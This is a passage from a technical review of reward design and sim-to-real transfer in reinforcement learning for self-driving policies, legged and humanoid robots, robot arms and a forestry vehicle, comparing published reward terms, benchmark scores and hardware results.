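Other researchers have used self-play, in which one policy controls many of the cars in a scene and so learns to drive among copies of itself. The best-known example is Gigaflow (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025), whose cars learned without human demonstrations and drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. Its reward still had several terms. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh et al., 2026) reuses what it calls the Gigaflow shaping, which includes terms for lane centring, lane alignment, speed and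 comfort as well as for collisions and reaching the goal.

Gigaflow gives each simulated car its own random weights for these reward terms and includes the weights in what the car observes. A car with a large collision penalty may therefore meet one with a very small penalty. The designer still has to tune the weights, as Jaeger and colleagues note, but does so after training, when choosing them for the finished driver.

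Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, built a similar system for the Estonian city of Tartu. They rewarded each car for keeping to a randomly chosen line up to 30 centimetres left or right of the lane centre. The cars mostly followed this encoded habit, driving close to their assigned lines except when a line lay so far to the right that the road edge may have got in the way.

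Several of these systems have scores on Val14, a set of 1,118 15-second scenes from nuPlan, a simulator that uses recordings of real traffic. The scores below are out of 100 and are for the version in which surrounding cars react. DriveRL is the driving policy in *DriveZero* (2026), a report by He, Hu and colleagues at the carmaker Xiaomi.

| Policy | Lane-centring term | Val14 score |
|---|---|---|
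| CaRL, 500 million samples | No | 90.6 |
| CaRL, 1 billion samples | No | 93.1 |
| Gigaflow | Yes | 93.8 |
| TerraZero | Yes | 94.2 |
| DriveRL | Yes | 94.3 |

The policies trained with a lane-centring term score slightly higher, but they also used different maps, networks and amounts of training. Gigaflow used about a trillion samples, a thousand times as many as the larger CaRL run, although its faster simulator kept the amount of computation similar. For comparison, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scores 92.1. On this benchmark, a policy trained without lane centring scores within about a point of the best, and there is no sign that lane centring does harm.

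DriveRL's reward combines the two approaches. It multiplies six scores between 0 and 1, including ones for lane position, comfort and speeding, so a car cannot make up for a bad score on one with a good score on another. Over a 22-second run, the product adds at most 1 to the return. Reaching a goal adds 0.5, and a collision subtracts 1.

If a car standing in its lane gets the maximum score on all six, staying put returns 1, arriving returns 1.5 and crashing halfway returns −0.5. This ranks the outcomes correctly, but driving has a higher expected return than staying put unless the car crashes in at least a quarter of runs.

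### The case for more specific rewards

Sisask and colleagues started with a fairly general reward and found that it left out too much. They trained two policies, which scored between 17 and 30 on three CARLA benchmarks where Gigaflow had scored between 92 and 99. Both networks were about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's and had never trained on CARLA's maps, so the reward is only one possible reason. But the particular mistakes Sisask and colleagues describe do point to missing or badly defined terms:

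- The reward penalised crossing a stop line on red, and the line spanned only the car's own lane. In about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected, the car had swerved round the line through the oncoming lane.
- Most of the other violations came from a mismatch in definitions. The car had already crossed the line when the light changed, which CARLA counts as an offence and the training reward did not.
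- No term dealt with pedestrians waiting at a crossing, and the car stopped for them in only 39 per cent of tests.
- No term dealt with giving way. When two cars met at a junction, the one on the main road yielded to the one on the side road 59 per cent of the time. Hiding the stop lines changed the behaviour in just one of 63 tests.

There were no collisions in those junction tests, so a reward that counted only collisions would not have penalised the cars' behaviour. The cars had learned to share the road with copies of themselves, but human drivers expect cars on the side road to wait. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this mismatch as a main obstacle to using self-play on real roads, because a policy that maximises its reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people.

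Sisask and colleagues therefore want the reward to include more terms, such as penalties for running a red light and for passing a waiting pedestrian. They have not found a general rule for deciding whether a car has given way, and suggest learning that from human driving instead.

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, make a related case for dense safety terms. With a collision penalty alone, a near miss scores the same as a careful drive, so they recommend adding a continuous penalty for risk, based for instance on the time left before two vehicles would collide. They also class keeping in lane as obedience to traffic rules, which would make it part of the task rather than a hint about how to do it. That is reasonable for staying within the lane markings, but it is a weaker justification for rewarding a car for staying in the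 exact middle, which the law does not generally require.

### Tests on real roads

Val14 scores are weak evidence of how well a policy would drive in real traffic, because the simulated cars that react to it follow a simple formula for keeping their distance. *DriveZero* says this is why self-play barely improved DriveRL's score on Val14. The Xiaomi team still uses self-play to train the version that drives real cars.

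According to *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), few policies trained in driving simulators have reached real vehicles. Most rely on inputs that only a simulator provides, and their commands suit the simulated car's dynamics. A better reward would solve neither problem. Sisask and colleagues encountered the problem with dynamics even when moving from one simulator to another. Their cars made almost no progress in CARLA until they randomised how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration during training.

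In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on crude images of a world made of boxes, then used real camera data to retrain only the part that processes images. The policy scored 38.5 on HUGSIM, a simulator reconstructed from recordings of real streets. Among the planners in the comparison that had learned from human driving, the best scored 38.1. The test used realistic images, but the car still drove in a simulator.

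Jaeger and colleagues leave tests on real cars to future work, and the collision and off-road rates in the Tartu study are still too high for real traffic. *DriveZero*, from the Xiaomi team, reports that DriveRL has driven a small fleet in real traffic, including on a crowded city road, and there is a video of it. The report doesn't give the distance driven or the number of collisions or human interventions. The road version also trained on different driving logs from the version tested on the benchmark, with self-play and extensive domain randomisation, so there are no matching simulated and real-world scores from which to calculate a sim-to-real gap.

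## Legged robots trained with many reward terms and with few

Walking policies trained in simulation are used on real robots far more often than driving policies are used on real vehicles, so there is better evidence of how well their rewards work outside simulation. These rewards usually have many terms. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) reports that designers of humanoid controllers have often used more than 20. In 2025 and 2026, several groups got real robots to walk using far fewer terms, or rewards that didn't specify the gait. They moved most of the knowledge they had removed from the reward into another part of the training system.

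### A reward with 19 terms

Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, trained a policy for the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. The policy receives a commanded velocity and sets target positions for the robot's 12 joints. Its reward adds up five positive terms and 14 penalties, which fall into four groups:

| Purpose | Terms and weights |
|---|---|
| The task | Matching the commanded speed and direction (5), matching the commanded turning rate (5) |
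| A prescribed gait | Foot synchrony (10), time in the air (5), foot clearance of 8 cm (5), unequal air times (−1) |
| Posture | Tilt (−5), rolling and pitching (−2), joints away from the standing pose (−0.75) |
| Hardware and contacts | Joint at its position limit (−100), joint at its speed limit (−10), thigh contact (−10), jerky commands (−1.5), calf contact (−1), foot slip (−1), joint speed (−0.015), torque (−0.0005), joint acceleration (−0.0002), foot force (−0.00002) |

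Only the two velocity terms measure what the user asked for. The foot-synchrony term has the largest positive weight. It multiplies six factors, two for pairs of feet that should touch down together and four for pairs that should alternate. Together, these factors describe a two-beat gait such as a trot. The air-time term rewards each foot for staying off the ground longer than 0.175 seconds. The positive weights add up to 30, and 20 of that is for gait.

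These proportions are a poor guide to what the policy will do, because a term affects training only if its value differs between the behaviours the policy might choose. If the published clearance formula measures how far each foot's height is from 8 centimetres, in metres, a robot with all four feet flat on the floor still gets 5 × e^(−0.32) ≈ 3.6 of the 5 points, so lifting its feet can add at most 1.4. The synchrony term is more sensitive, because its six factors are multiplied together. If they lie between 0 and 1, a robot that scores 0.9 on each gets only 5.3 of the 10 points.

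The penalties vary even more. The joint-limit penalty is zero while every joint stays within its range, but a single violation cancels the most the velocity terms can add in ten steps. The smallest weight in the table applies to the sum of the squared foot forces. That penalty is 0.07 when a standing robot puts 30 newtons on each foot, and 1.8 when the robot lands on one foot with 300 newtons. To find out how much a term matters, an engineer has to track its contribution during training or train again without it. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz do not report a run without the gait term.

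They explain why they added many of the terms, several of them in response to past failures. Some earlier policies drove a joint to its limit for a single step, so they gave the joint-limit penalty a very large weight. Others scraped their calves along the ground when walking backwards, so they added the contact penalties. The foot-force penalty is meant to soften landings and lower the risk of damage.

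On the real robot, the policy walked over gravel, sand and slopes, reached 2 metres per second, and stumbled but stayed up after three kicks of increasing strength. It followed a changing velocity command about as well as the manufacturer's own controller. A heavily shaped reward therefore doesn't always prevent transfer. The reward alone doesn't explain the transfer, though, because Dowdy and Chagas Vaz also used domain randomisation and a model of the motors learned from recordings of the real robot. Before they added the motor model, they had significant trouble with the sim-to-real gap.

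### Movements that only a simulator allows

Robots trained without extra reward terms provide the best argument for using them. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged A1 robot with a reward only for matching the commanded velocity. Its average speed was within 0.02 metres per second of the command at all four speeds they tested, while a policy trained with 13 additional hand-written terms was off by up to 0.08.

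The more accurate policy moved by vibrating its feet violently against the ground. Its cost of transport, which is power divided by weight times speed, was between 5 and 14, compared with about 1.4 to 1.5 for the policy with the extra terms. Escontrela and colleagues judged it too violent to try on the real robot. The policy did extremely well on the true reward in simulation, so it had no shaping gap. Its gait depended on errors in the simulated physics, much like the gaits Mouret and colleagues evolved.

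A humanoid provides a similar comparison on hardware. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, trained policies for TOCABI, which is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 100 kilograms. They varied how training discouraged abrupt changes in motor torque. The errors below are squared differences between commanded and actual velocity, so lower is better:

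| How training discouraged abrupt changes | Error in simulation | Error walking forwards on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.0037 | Failed to walk |
| Penalties in the reward | 0.0040 | 0.0181 |
| Penalty on how sharply the policy reacts to its inputs | 0.0042 | 0.0155 |
| Limits built into the policy network | 0.0039 | 0.0315 |

The policy without smoothing vibrated and failed in all three hardware tests, which were walking forwards, turning, and both together. The differences in simulated error are tiny compared with the variation within each row, so this policy was not meaningfully better at walking in simulation, but nothing in its simulated error indicated that it would fail on hardware. Training with domain randomisation, including delays of 2 to 10 milliseconds in the motor commands, did not prevent the vibration.

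Penalties on abrupt changes compensate for simulated motors that respond instantly. However, engineers must balance these penalties against the task by hand, according to *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026).

Shin and colleagues prefer to build the smoothness into the network instead. They divide each layer's matrix of weights by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch its input. A small change in the sensor readings can then cause only a limited change in the command. One multiplier sets how strict the limit is, and it still needs tuning. The robot walked steadily with a multiplier of 0.2, but its movements were jittery at 1.0 and the policy failed to learn at 0.1.

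*Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* (2026) uses two rewards for its drones, one for policies tested in simulation and one for policies that will fly on the real platform. The reward for real flight has a larger penalty on changes between commands and looser terms for position and velocity, which weakens the incentive to remove small tracking errors that matter only in simulation. Because the paper's simulated and real results come from differently trained policies, the difference between them doesn't measure the sim-to-real gap alone.

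These experiments support reward terms that describe what the motors can do, but provide much less support for terms that prescribe a gait. Of the 13 terms that Escontrela and colleagues compared against, only a reward for long footsteps concerns stepping. The others deal with posture, contacts and motors.

### Gaits fixed in advance

Rewards with many terms take a lot of work to tune. The Go1 reward has 19 weights, and testing every combination of just three values per weight would take more than a billion three-hour training runs. Engineers therefore change a few weights at a time, or have a language model write the reward.

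Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) note in *Towards bridging the gap* that when a robot behaves differently from its simulation, engineers often adjust the reward, sometimes many times. A weight chosen this way partly corrects for an error in the simulator, so it may be wrong once somebody improves the simulator, just as some Hungry-Thirsty rewards suited only one learning algorithm.

Gait terms also fix parts of the movement that training could otherwise optimize. *FORGE* (2026) rewards a humanoid for having each foot on the ground at specified times and for moving its hands along set paths, which give a later training stage a reference that resembles human arm swing. But a single gait is rarely best at every speed. Four-legged mammals save energy by changing gait as they speed up, and a reward that is largest for trotting discourages a robot from learning to do the same.

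Even a reward for tracking a commanded velocity can be too specific. In their review *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026) note that it can prevent a robot from learning to jump over gaps. A robot commanded to move at half a metre per second loses reward whenever it speeds up before a jump.

*SHOES* (2026) describes gait rewards, including one for following a trot schedule, that helped in the first stage of training but did harm in the second. The second stage adapts the policy to changed hardware, with all the first-stage shaping terms set to zero. When the researchers left them on, the policy collapsed into standing still or walking very cautiously. The policy keeps its gait without these terms because the network from the first stage stays frozen inside the final policy.

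A prescribed movement can also be wrong for some terrain. For this reason, *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (Zhang, Klemm and colleagues, 2026) does not reward particular footholds. A four-legged robot climbing onto a high box should put its feet near the edge and push with its knees, but on stepping stones a foot near the edge is likely to slip off. A reward for keeping feet away from edges would therefore help the robot cross the stones but discourage a good way of climbing the box.

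The Go1's 8-centimetre clearance target would probably not stop it climbing an 18-centimetre stair, because raising one foot 10 centimetres too high reduces the reward by less than half a point per step under the formula as interpreted above. The synchrony term could do more harm on stepping stones, where two good footholds may not be within reach at the same moment. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz did not test either case on the robot.

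### Humanoids in fifteen minutes

Seo and colleagues trained walking policies for two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, in 15 minutes on one graphics card. Their reward has fewer than ten terms, which is fewer than usual. Some reward the robot for matching the commanded speed and turning rate and for not falling. The others still specify how it should walk: the height of the swinging foot, closeness to a default pose, parallel and uncrossed feet, an upright torso and smooth commands from the policy.

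More knowledge sits outside the reward:

- A training run ends as soon as any part of the robot except its feet touches the ground.
- The learning algorithm also trains on mirrored copies of the robot's experience, which encourages a symmetric walk.
- The penalties start small and grow as the robot learns to stay up for longer.
- The simulator varies the robot's mass, friction, motor settings and delays, and pushes the robot every few seconds.

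Seo and colleagues trained their two algorithms, which reuse past experience, and PPO, the standard algorithm for this kind of work, with the same short reward. PPO learned much more slowly, so the short reward does not account for most of the speed. They value a short reward mainly because it lets them search quickly for good settings. They did not train a version with 20 terms, so their results cannot show how the missing terms would have helped or hurt.

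They ran policies on both real robots but report no measurements of how well the robots walked. Their most detailed hardware example is a G1 that completes a dance lasting more than two minutes. That policy learned from a different reward, one for following recorded human movement.

### Four terms and a measured robot

Bjelonic and colleagues cut the reward to four terms by making the simulator more accurate. For the four-legged robot ANYmal, the reward at each step is

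r = 0.2 × velocity match − 1.0 × collision − κ × (0.00016 × energy + 0.1 × touchdown speed)

The collision term covers thighs that hit something and joints that hit their limits. The touchdown term penalises feet that land fast, because hard landings are noisy and wear out the gears. A rigid-body simulator does not model gear wear, so its physics would not discourage such landings. The factor κ starts at 0 and reaches one half after about 500 rounds of training, because large early penalties can keep a robot from finding any gait.

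The energy term replaces a set of separately weighted penalties with a physical quantity. It adds the heat lost in the motor coils, the mechanical power at the joints, and the power that goes into raising or lowering the robot's mass. The heat is proportional to the square of the torque, with a multiplier that depends on the motor's resistance, gearing and torque constant. An engineer who penalises torque and joint speed separately has to guess how to trade one off against the other, but here the motor's properties determine the trade-off. The term divides the total by one plus the square of the commanded speed, because faster walking needs more power.

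To fit the simulator to the real robot, Bjelonic and colleagues hung the robot in the air, swung its legs for about 20 seconds and recorded the joint angles. They then searched for the values of 49 settings that made the simulated legs follow the same paths: inertia, damping, friction and position offset for each of the 12 joints, and one delay for the whole robot. With these fitted, they randomised ground friction, pushes and terrain during training, but not the robot's dynamics.

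They also trained ANYmal policies with the same reward in three versions of the simulator. The policy trained without a motor model failed to walk forwards, and a safety crane caught the robot. With either an existing learned motor model or the newly fitted settings, the robot walked at about 0.85 metres per second when commanded to walk at 1. The four-term reward was therefore not enough without a simulator that accounted for the motors. Engineers might have put this knowledge into a longer reward, but here it was in the simulator, and 20 seconds of measurements could supply it.

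The main result is a 32 per cent lower cost of transport, at 1.27 for the ANYmal D and 1.86 in an earlier test of the older ANYmal C. On one battery charge, the newer robot walked 4.1 kilometres and the older one 2.6. The tests used different robots and controllers at different temperatures, 10 °C and 26 °C, so the improvement does not measure the benefit of a shorter reward.

Bjelonic and colleagues attribute the saving to a gait with straighter knees, which they say became possible once they stopped randomising the dynamics in training. This is plausible, since Frey and colleagues also note that randomisation produces an average solution that does not suit any particular robot perfectly. A penalty for leaving a bent-kneed default pose would also have discouraged the straighter gait.

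The fitted simulator still did not model the battery's limits. In a separate running test, the simulated ANYmal reached about 4 metres per second, but the real robot peaked near 3 because the battery could not deliver more than 32 amperes.

### Rewards for arriving

Zhang and colleagues reward a robot for being in the right place at the end of a run, "without constraining how it reaches the goal". The main term counts only during the last four seconds and depends on the remaining distance d in metres:

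1 / (1 + 0.25d²)

In those last seconds, a robot at the goal gets the full reward, and one 2 metres away gets half. Before then, the robot can detour, slow down or take a run-up without losing any of this reward.

The reward also has a smaller bonus for moving roughly towards the goal, which resembles the one that led Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle to ride in circles. The robot earns it whenever it moves within 60 degrees of the goal's direction at between 0.3 and 2 metres per second. A robot circling far from the goal would earn it for about a third of each lap. But the robot also earns the full bonus at every step it spends within half a metre of the goal, so circling cannot earn more than arriving and staying there.

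The complete reward has 14 terms. Four describe the task, although one also rewards a particular standing posture at the goal. Seven penalize things like jerky commands and hard contacts. The last three keep the joints away from their limits, where the simulation can become unrealistic, so they encode knowledge about the simulator. The count is somewhat arbitrary, because one term, for "undesired events", covers seven different faults, including stumbling, slipping and leaping on flat ground.

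Some of the expert knowledge is in the rules for ending a run. A run stops with a penalty if the robot tips too far or hits its body too hard. It also stops if the robot has moved less than half a metre in five seconds while still more than a metre from the goal, which rules out waiting in a dead end. Another rule limits how sharply a thigh may accelerate while the foot is on the ground. Zhang and colleagues set this limit at 60 metres per second squared for the four-legged ANYmal, based on measurements of dogs, and at 100 for the two-legged TRON1, based on measurements of humans. The robots then learned to land softly. ANYmal lowered itself onto its knees, and TRON1 drew in its supporting leg to absorb the shock.

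With the same reward, both robots crossed terrain they had not trained on. ANYmal climbed up and down 1-metre obstacles and ran a parkour course at up to 2 metres per second. When some loose stepping stones tilted under it, it recovered by using its knees, although the reward included a small penalty for doing so. Zhang and colleagues warn that such contacts may strain robots designed to touch the ground only with their feet.

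These are demonstrations, and the success rates in the paper come from simulation. Training the ANYmal policies took the equivalent of about 60 days on a single graphics card, split across eight cards, compared with Seo and colleagues' 15 minutes. The less specific reward does not by itself explain the difference, because ANYmal had to learn a much harder task that included interpreting camera data. Training also used a learned motor model, domain randomisation and terrain that grew harder as the robot improved.

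### The same knowledge in different places

Four items of knowledge show how little the number of terms reveals:

| Knowledge | Go1, 19 terms | G1 and T1, under 10 terms | ANYmal, 4 terms | ANYmal and TRON1, 14 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep joints off their stops | Penalty | Bounds on the policy's commands | Safety code in the controller, and a penalty | Penalty from 95 per cent of the limit |
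| Touch the ground only with the feet | Penalties for thighs and calves | The run ends | Penalty for thighs | Small penalty |
| Avoid jerky movement | Penalty | Penalty that grows during training | Energy term and fitted joint model | Penalty |
| Lift the feet | Rewards for clearance and time in the air | Reward for foot height | No term | No term |

A rule that ends the run can be stricter than a penalty. A policy trained with a small penalty for contact will still make contact if that helps enough with the task, as ANYmal's did. Seo and colleagues' reward has half as many terms as the Go1's, but their robots could never have learned to climb with their knees, because any knee contact ended the run.

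Only the last row shows knowledge that some designers removed completely. Their robots still learned to lift their feet, because a robot that drags its feet cannot climb stairs or cross rough ground. Zhang and colleagues do penalise stumbling, which a clearance term is meant to prevent. A robot with that penalty can lift its feet as high as the ground requires.

### Recordings of animals and people

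Motion priors encode the expert's knowledge in data. Escontrela and colleagues replaced the 13 hand-written terms with a reward learned from 4.5 seconds of recordings of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning. After converting the dog's movements to fit the A1's body, they trained a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish short transitions in the recordings from the robot's. The robot earned a "style" reward for movements that the discriminator classified as the dog's. The style reward had a weight of 0.65, and the reward for matching the commanded velocity had a weight of 0.35.

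In simulation, the resulting policy missed the commanded speeds by up to 0.09 metres per second, about as much as the policy with hand-written terms. It used less energy, with a cost of transport between 0.93 and 1.12. On the real robot, it changed from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 metres per second, without a hand-written rule for when to change. Krack and colleagues' objection to rewards learned from experts still applies, since such a reward favours the recorded solution, but this robot could also move at speeds not in the recordings.

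A motion prior does not necessarily replace the terms that protect the hardware. All of Shin and colleagues' TOCABI policies had a motion prior, but the policy without smoothing still vibrated too much to walk. How the policies controlled the motors may explain part of the difference between TOCABI and the A1. The A1's policy set target positions 30 times a second, while TOCABI's set torques directly 250 times a second, which gave it more opportunity to vibrate.

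*PDM* (2026) also combines recorded motion with hand-written terms. For tasks such as crawling, climbing a box and a forward flip, its reward specifies the goal, and reference motions supply the style. The reward for walking and stairs still includes terms for foot clearance and the time each foot stays on the ground. *PDM* also adds regularisation terms for the tests on real robots.

### Unprogrammed movements in a cable-routing arm

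The clearest test of a hardware-protecting term comes from a robot arm that threads cables through U-shaped clips. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SILO*, gave it a short reward at each step:

r = exp(−c·d₁) + exp(−c·d₂) + grasped + success

Here d₁ and d₂ are the distances from the clip's centre to the two pieces of cable nearest the gripper, and c is a constant. Of the last two terms, the first is 1 when the arm holds the cable securely and the second is 1 when the cable is in the clip. Each is otherwise 0.

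The policy learned two movements that the reward does not specify. It angled the gripper to push the cable towards the opening, and it swung to one side of the clip when the cable's curve made this necessary. The real arm made both movements without further training. It succeeded in 24 of 24 trials with one clip, 22 of 24 with two and 18 of 24 with three. An earlier system trained on human demonstrations had succeeded in 19, 14 and 12. Tao and colleagues caution that the comparison is uneven, because their system is given the position and shape of each clip beforehand.

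The reward could be short partly because the arm learned only a small part of the job. A conventional motion planner grasped the cable and carried it to just behind the clip, where the policy took over. From there, moving closer to the goal is nearly always better, so a reward based on distance is much safer than it would be in a maze. Varying the starting position in training also helped. The policy succeeded in 5 of 20 real trials without deliberate variation and in 15 with variation of up to 40 centimetres.

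Tao and colleagues also tested a penalty for touching the table or the clip. With a conventional controller, the real arm succeeded in 10 of 20 trials when training included the penalty and in none of 20 when it did not. They then removed the penalty and ran a simulator while the arm worked. Each command moved a simulated arm first, and the real arm copied its joint positions. Because the simulated arm cannot pass through the table, the real arm was never commanded to do so. This version succeeded in 15 of 20 trials. Some of that improvement came from a better match between the simulated and real controllers, so the contact penalty and the running simulator are not exact substitutes. The running simulator also makes the arm stop and start at every step, which limits the method to slow tasks.

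## Humanoid policies ranked in simulation and on the robot

A single training run produces thousands of slightly different policies, because every update changes the network. Engineers save some of them and later choose one for the robot. Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, describe the usual method as cherry-picking, in which engineers wait until the reward has levelled off, try several high-scoring policies on the robot, and keep one that works. Khor and Weng tested whether engineers could use a score from simulation to choose the policy instead.

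They trained the Unitree G1 humanoid twice, with the same program but different random seeds. The real robot then stepped on the spot using each of 13 policies from the two runs. In a riskier test, it walked over foam pads, baseballs and frisbees using another five policies. For both tests, they ranked the policies by average reward on the robot and compared this order with the order in simulation.

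### Spearman's rank correlation

To compare two orders, Khor and Weng used Spearman's rank correlation. Like Kendall's tau, it ranges from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. If d is the difference between a policy's two ranks, and there are n policies with no ties, it equals

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Because the differences are squared, one policy far out of place lowers the result more than several that are slightly out of place.

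| Test on the robot | Score used to rank the policies in simulation | Correlation with the real ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Stepping on the spot, 13 policies | Reward recorded during training | Negative |
| | Reward in a simulation of the test | Below 0.25 |
| | Reward while a trained attacker pushes the robot | Below 0.25 |
| | Worst-case estimate | 0.55 at best |
| Uneven ground, 5 policies, all measurable terms | Reward with simulated disturbances | 1.0 |
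| Uneven ground, 5 policies, stability terms only | Reward with simulated disturbances | −0.3 |
| | Worst-case estimate | Positive, up to 0.9 |

The correlation of −0.3 comes from only five policies, so swapping two ranks can change it greatly. With n = 5, the formula becomes 1 − Σd²/20, so −0.3 means that the squared rank differences add up to 26. For example, the policies that came first to fifth on the robot might have ranked 5, 1, 3, 4, 2 in simulation, which gives 16 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 9 = 26. Swapping the 5 and the 2 gives 2, 1, 3, 4, 5, which reduces the sum to 2 and raises the correlation to 0.9.

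Five policies can be ranked in 120 orders, and 41 of these give a rank correlation of −0.3 or less, so a random ranking would do this badly about a third of the time. It would match perfectly only once in 120 times. The five-policy test is therefore better evidence that simulation can rank policies correctly than that it can mislead.

The 13-policy result is harder to dismiss, but it also has a weakness. Policies saved after the reward has levelled off may be almost equally good, so small measurement errors can change their ranking. In that case, an engineer who picks the wrong policy loses little performance.

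### A worst-case score

Khor and Weng's own predictor starts from the states that a policy visits in simulation. It assumes that the real robot may spend more time in the bad ones, and calculates the lowest average reward that could result:

minimum of Σ w(s)r(s), subject to Σ w(s)²/q(s) − 1 ≤ k

Here r(s) is the reward in state s, q(s) is the share of time the simulated robot spends there, and w(s) is the altered share. The altered shares cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The constant k limits how far w(s) can differ from q(s). If k is 0, the two are equal and the result is the ordinary average reward.

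In an invented example, policy A earns 1 for 90 per cent of the time and 0 for the rest, while policy B always earns 0.85. A has the higher average in simulation. If k is 1, A's bad moments can grow from 10 to 40 per cent of the time, which lowers its score to 0.6, below B's unchanged 0.85. As long as no reward's share of the time has to fall to zero, the worst case equals the average minus √k times the standard deviation. The method therefore favours policies that perform consistently, which makes sense if a stumble that is rare in simulation may be common on a real floor.

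Khor and Weng also present a proof that their worst-case score ranks policies at least as well as the simulated average does, but the example contradicts it. If the simulator is exact, A is the better policy, yet the worst-case score ranks it lower. The proof's first step is that changing the shares lowers the variance of the reward, but in the example A's variance rises from 0.09 to 0.24.

The case for the method therefore rests on the experiments. In the stepping test, the estimate matched or beat the other predictors, but it reached 0.55 only at k = 2.5. Identifying this as the best value required the real ranking, and Khor and Weng acknowledge that choosing k is difficult.

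### What the robot could measure

Khor and Weng could not calculate the full training reward on the real G1. Some terms depend on the position and velocity of the pelvis, which the robot has no sensors to measure directly, and estimates from other sensors were too noisy. They therefore dropped those terms from the score. The main remaining terms reward an upright torso, slow rotation, moderate joint angles and speeds, small hip angles and staying up, so a robot standing still would do well on all of them.

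This also makes the negative correlation in the stepping test harder to interpret. The training reward included the pelvis terms and came from a different simulator, so the comparison does not meet Da and colleagues' condition that both sides use the same measure. The result below 0.25 is easier to interpret because it uses the shortened reward on both sides.

On uneven ground, the correlation fell from 1.0 to −0.3 when Khor and Weng changed only the reward used for scoring, from a fuller version to a stability version with just the two terms for the torso's angle and rotation. They attribute the perfect match to the fuller reward's balance of stability, efficiency and posture. Another possible explanation is that the simulator predicts joint movements better than it predicts how the torso sways on foam. The simulated test applied forces of up to 20 newtons to the ankles and feet instead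 of modelling the foam and baseballs used in the real test.

Even a reliable correlation of 1.0 would show only that rewards in simulation predict rewards on the robot. Khor and Weng explicitly leave aside whether the reward describes good walking. If several parcel robots kept their bodies level but left the heavy parcels behind, their shaped scores could still rank them identically in simulation and in the corridor. Checking whether the reward was right would require scoring the real robots by another measure, such as falls or distance covered.

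### Rankings by what the robot achieved

*SO-101 Bench* (2026) ranks policies by task success instead. Five systems for moving objects attempted the same 45 layouts in simulation and on a real robot. Four were policies trained on simulated demonstrations, and the fifth was a language-model agent that used a similar policy. The simulator overstated all five success rates but ranked the systems in the same order as the real-robot tests. The sample is again only five, and the researchers treat the result as evidence about the order, not about the exact success rates.

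Another option is a reward that sensors around the real robot can fully measure. For *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a small four-legged robot and rewarded it only for progress in a given direction, which an overhead camera measures. They report that policies trained in simulation transferred to the physical robot.

### A forestry vehicle that shook

Scoring real runs by the reward also misses any problem the designer did not foresee. Wiberg, Wallin and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-real transfer of active suspension control using deep reinforcement learning*, trained policies for a six-wheeled forestry vehicle that can raise and lower each wheel hydraulically. The basic reward credited reaching a target and making progress towards it, but progress counted for less if the vehicle drove too fast, leaned or put its weight unevenly on its wheels.

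Policy A was trained on this reward alone. Policy B also had a penalty for changes between consecutive commands. Policies C1 and C2 had the same penalty, and their training included sensor noise and delays of up to 0.7 seconds before the vehicle responded.

Policy A scored highest on the basic reward in simulation, even when the researchers added noise and delays to the test. Its score dropped sharply on the real vehicle. The policy kept switching its commands between extremes, which the simulated vehicle turned into smooth motion. A positioning error made two of its three real runs unusable, so the evidence for the size of the drop is weak.

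In some of the field tests, the vehicle shook and its hydraulic motors pulsed audibly. Wiberg and colleagues had not anticipated this, so no reward term covered it. They write that the reward did not adequately reflect what they saw. They could not have found the problem by watching the simulation, where all four policies moved smoothly.

The best policy also depended on the measure. C1 kept most of its simulated reward and looked and sounded best, but it reached the target in only two of three runs, while C2 reached it in all three.

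### A pushing robot with one real test

In the master's thesis *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Dense Reward Shaping and Domain Randomization*, Abekenov (2026) trained a robot arm in three ways to push a puck to a target. The sparse reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The dense reward also depended on the puck's distance from the target, its progress and the arm's distance from the puck.

| Training | Success in 100 simulated trials | Success on the robot |
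|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 79% | Not tested |
| Dense reward | 79% | Not tested |
| Dense reward with domain randomisation | 67% | 10 of 20 |

The dense reward made learning faster but did not improve the final success rate. Abekenov ran only the policy with the lowest simulated score on the real robot, expecting the other two to fail there. Abekenov ranks that policy best on the robot and concludes that success in simulation is an unreliable guide to success on the robot. Without tests of the other two, the thesis cannot confirm that ranking or show how either the dense reward or the randomisation affected transfer.

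The thesis also reports 80 per cent success on straight pushes, 8 out of 10, which would be better than in simulation. But its list of trials contains 12 such pushes with 8 successes, or 67 per cent, the same as in simulation. The real test was also easier, since it accepted 6 centimetres from the target instead of 5. Only one of the ten successful trials ended within 5 centimetres, although trials stopped at success and some might have got closer if they had continued.

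Three of the failed straight pushes stalled 6 to 7 centimetres from the target. Abekenov traces this to weak commands near the target and to the arm's controller, which gives way when it meets resistance. The randomised training varied the object's mass, the friction and the sensor noise, but not how much the arm gives way.

### Different rewards on the same humanoid

A few studies change the reward and then measure the results on hardware. *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking* (van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues, 2024) compared two rewards for the humanoid Digit. One used a clock to prescribe when each foot should be on the ground. The other left the timing open, as long as the robot regularly had only one foot down while walking, but still had terms for posture, foot position and smoothness.

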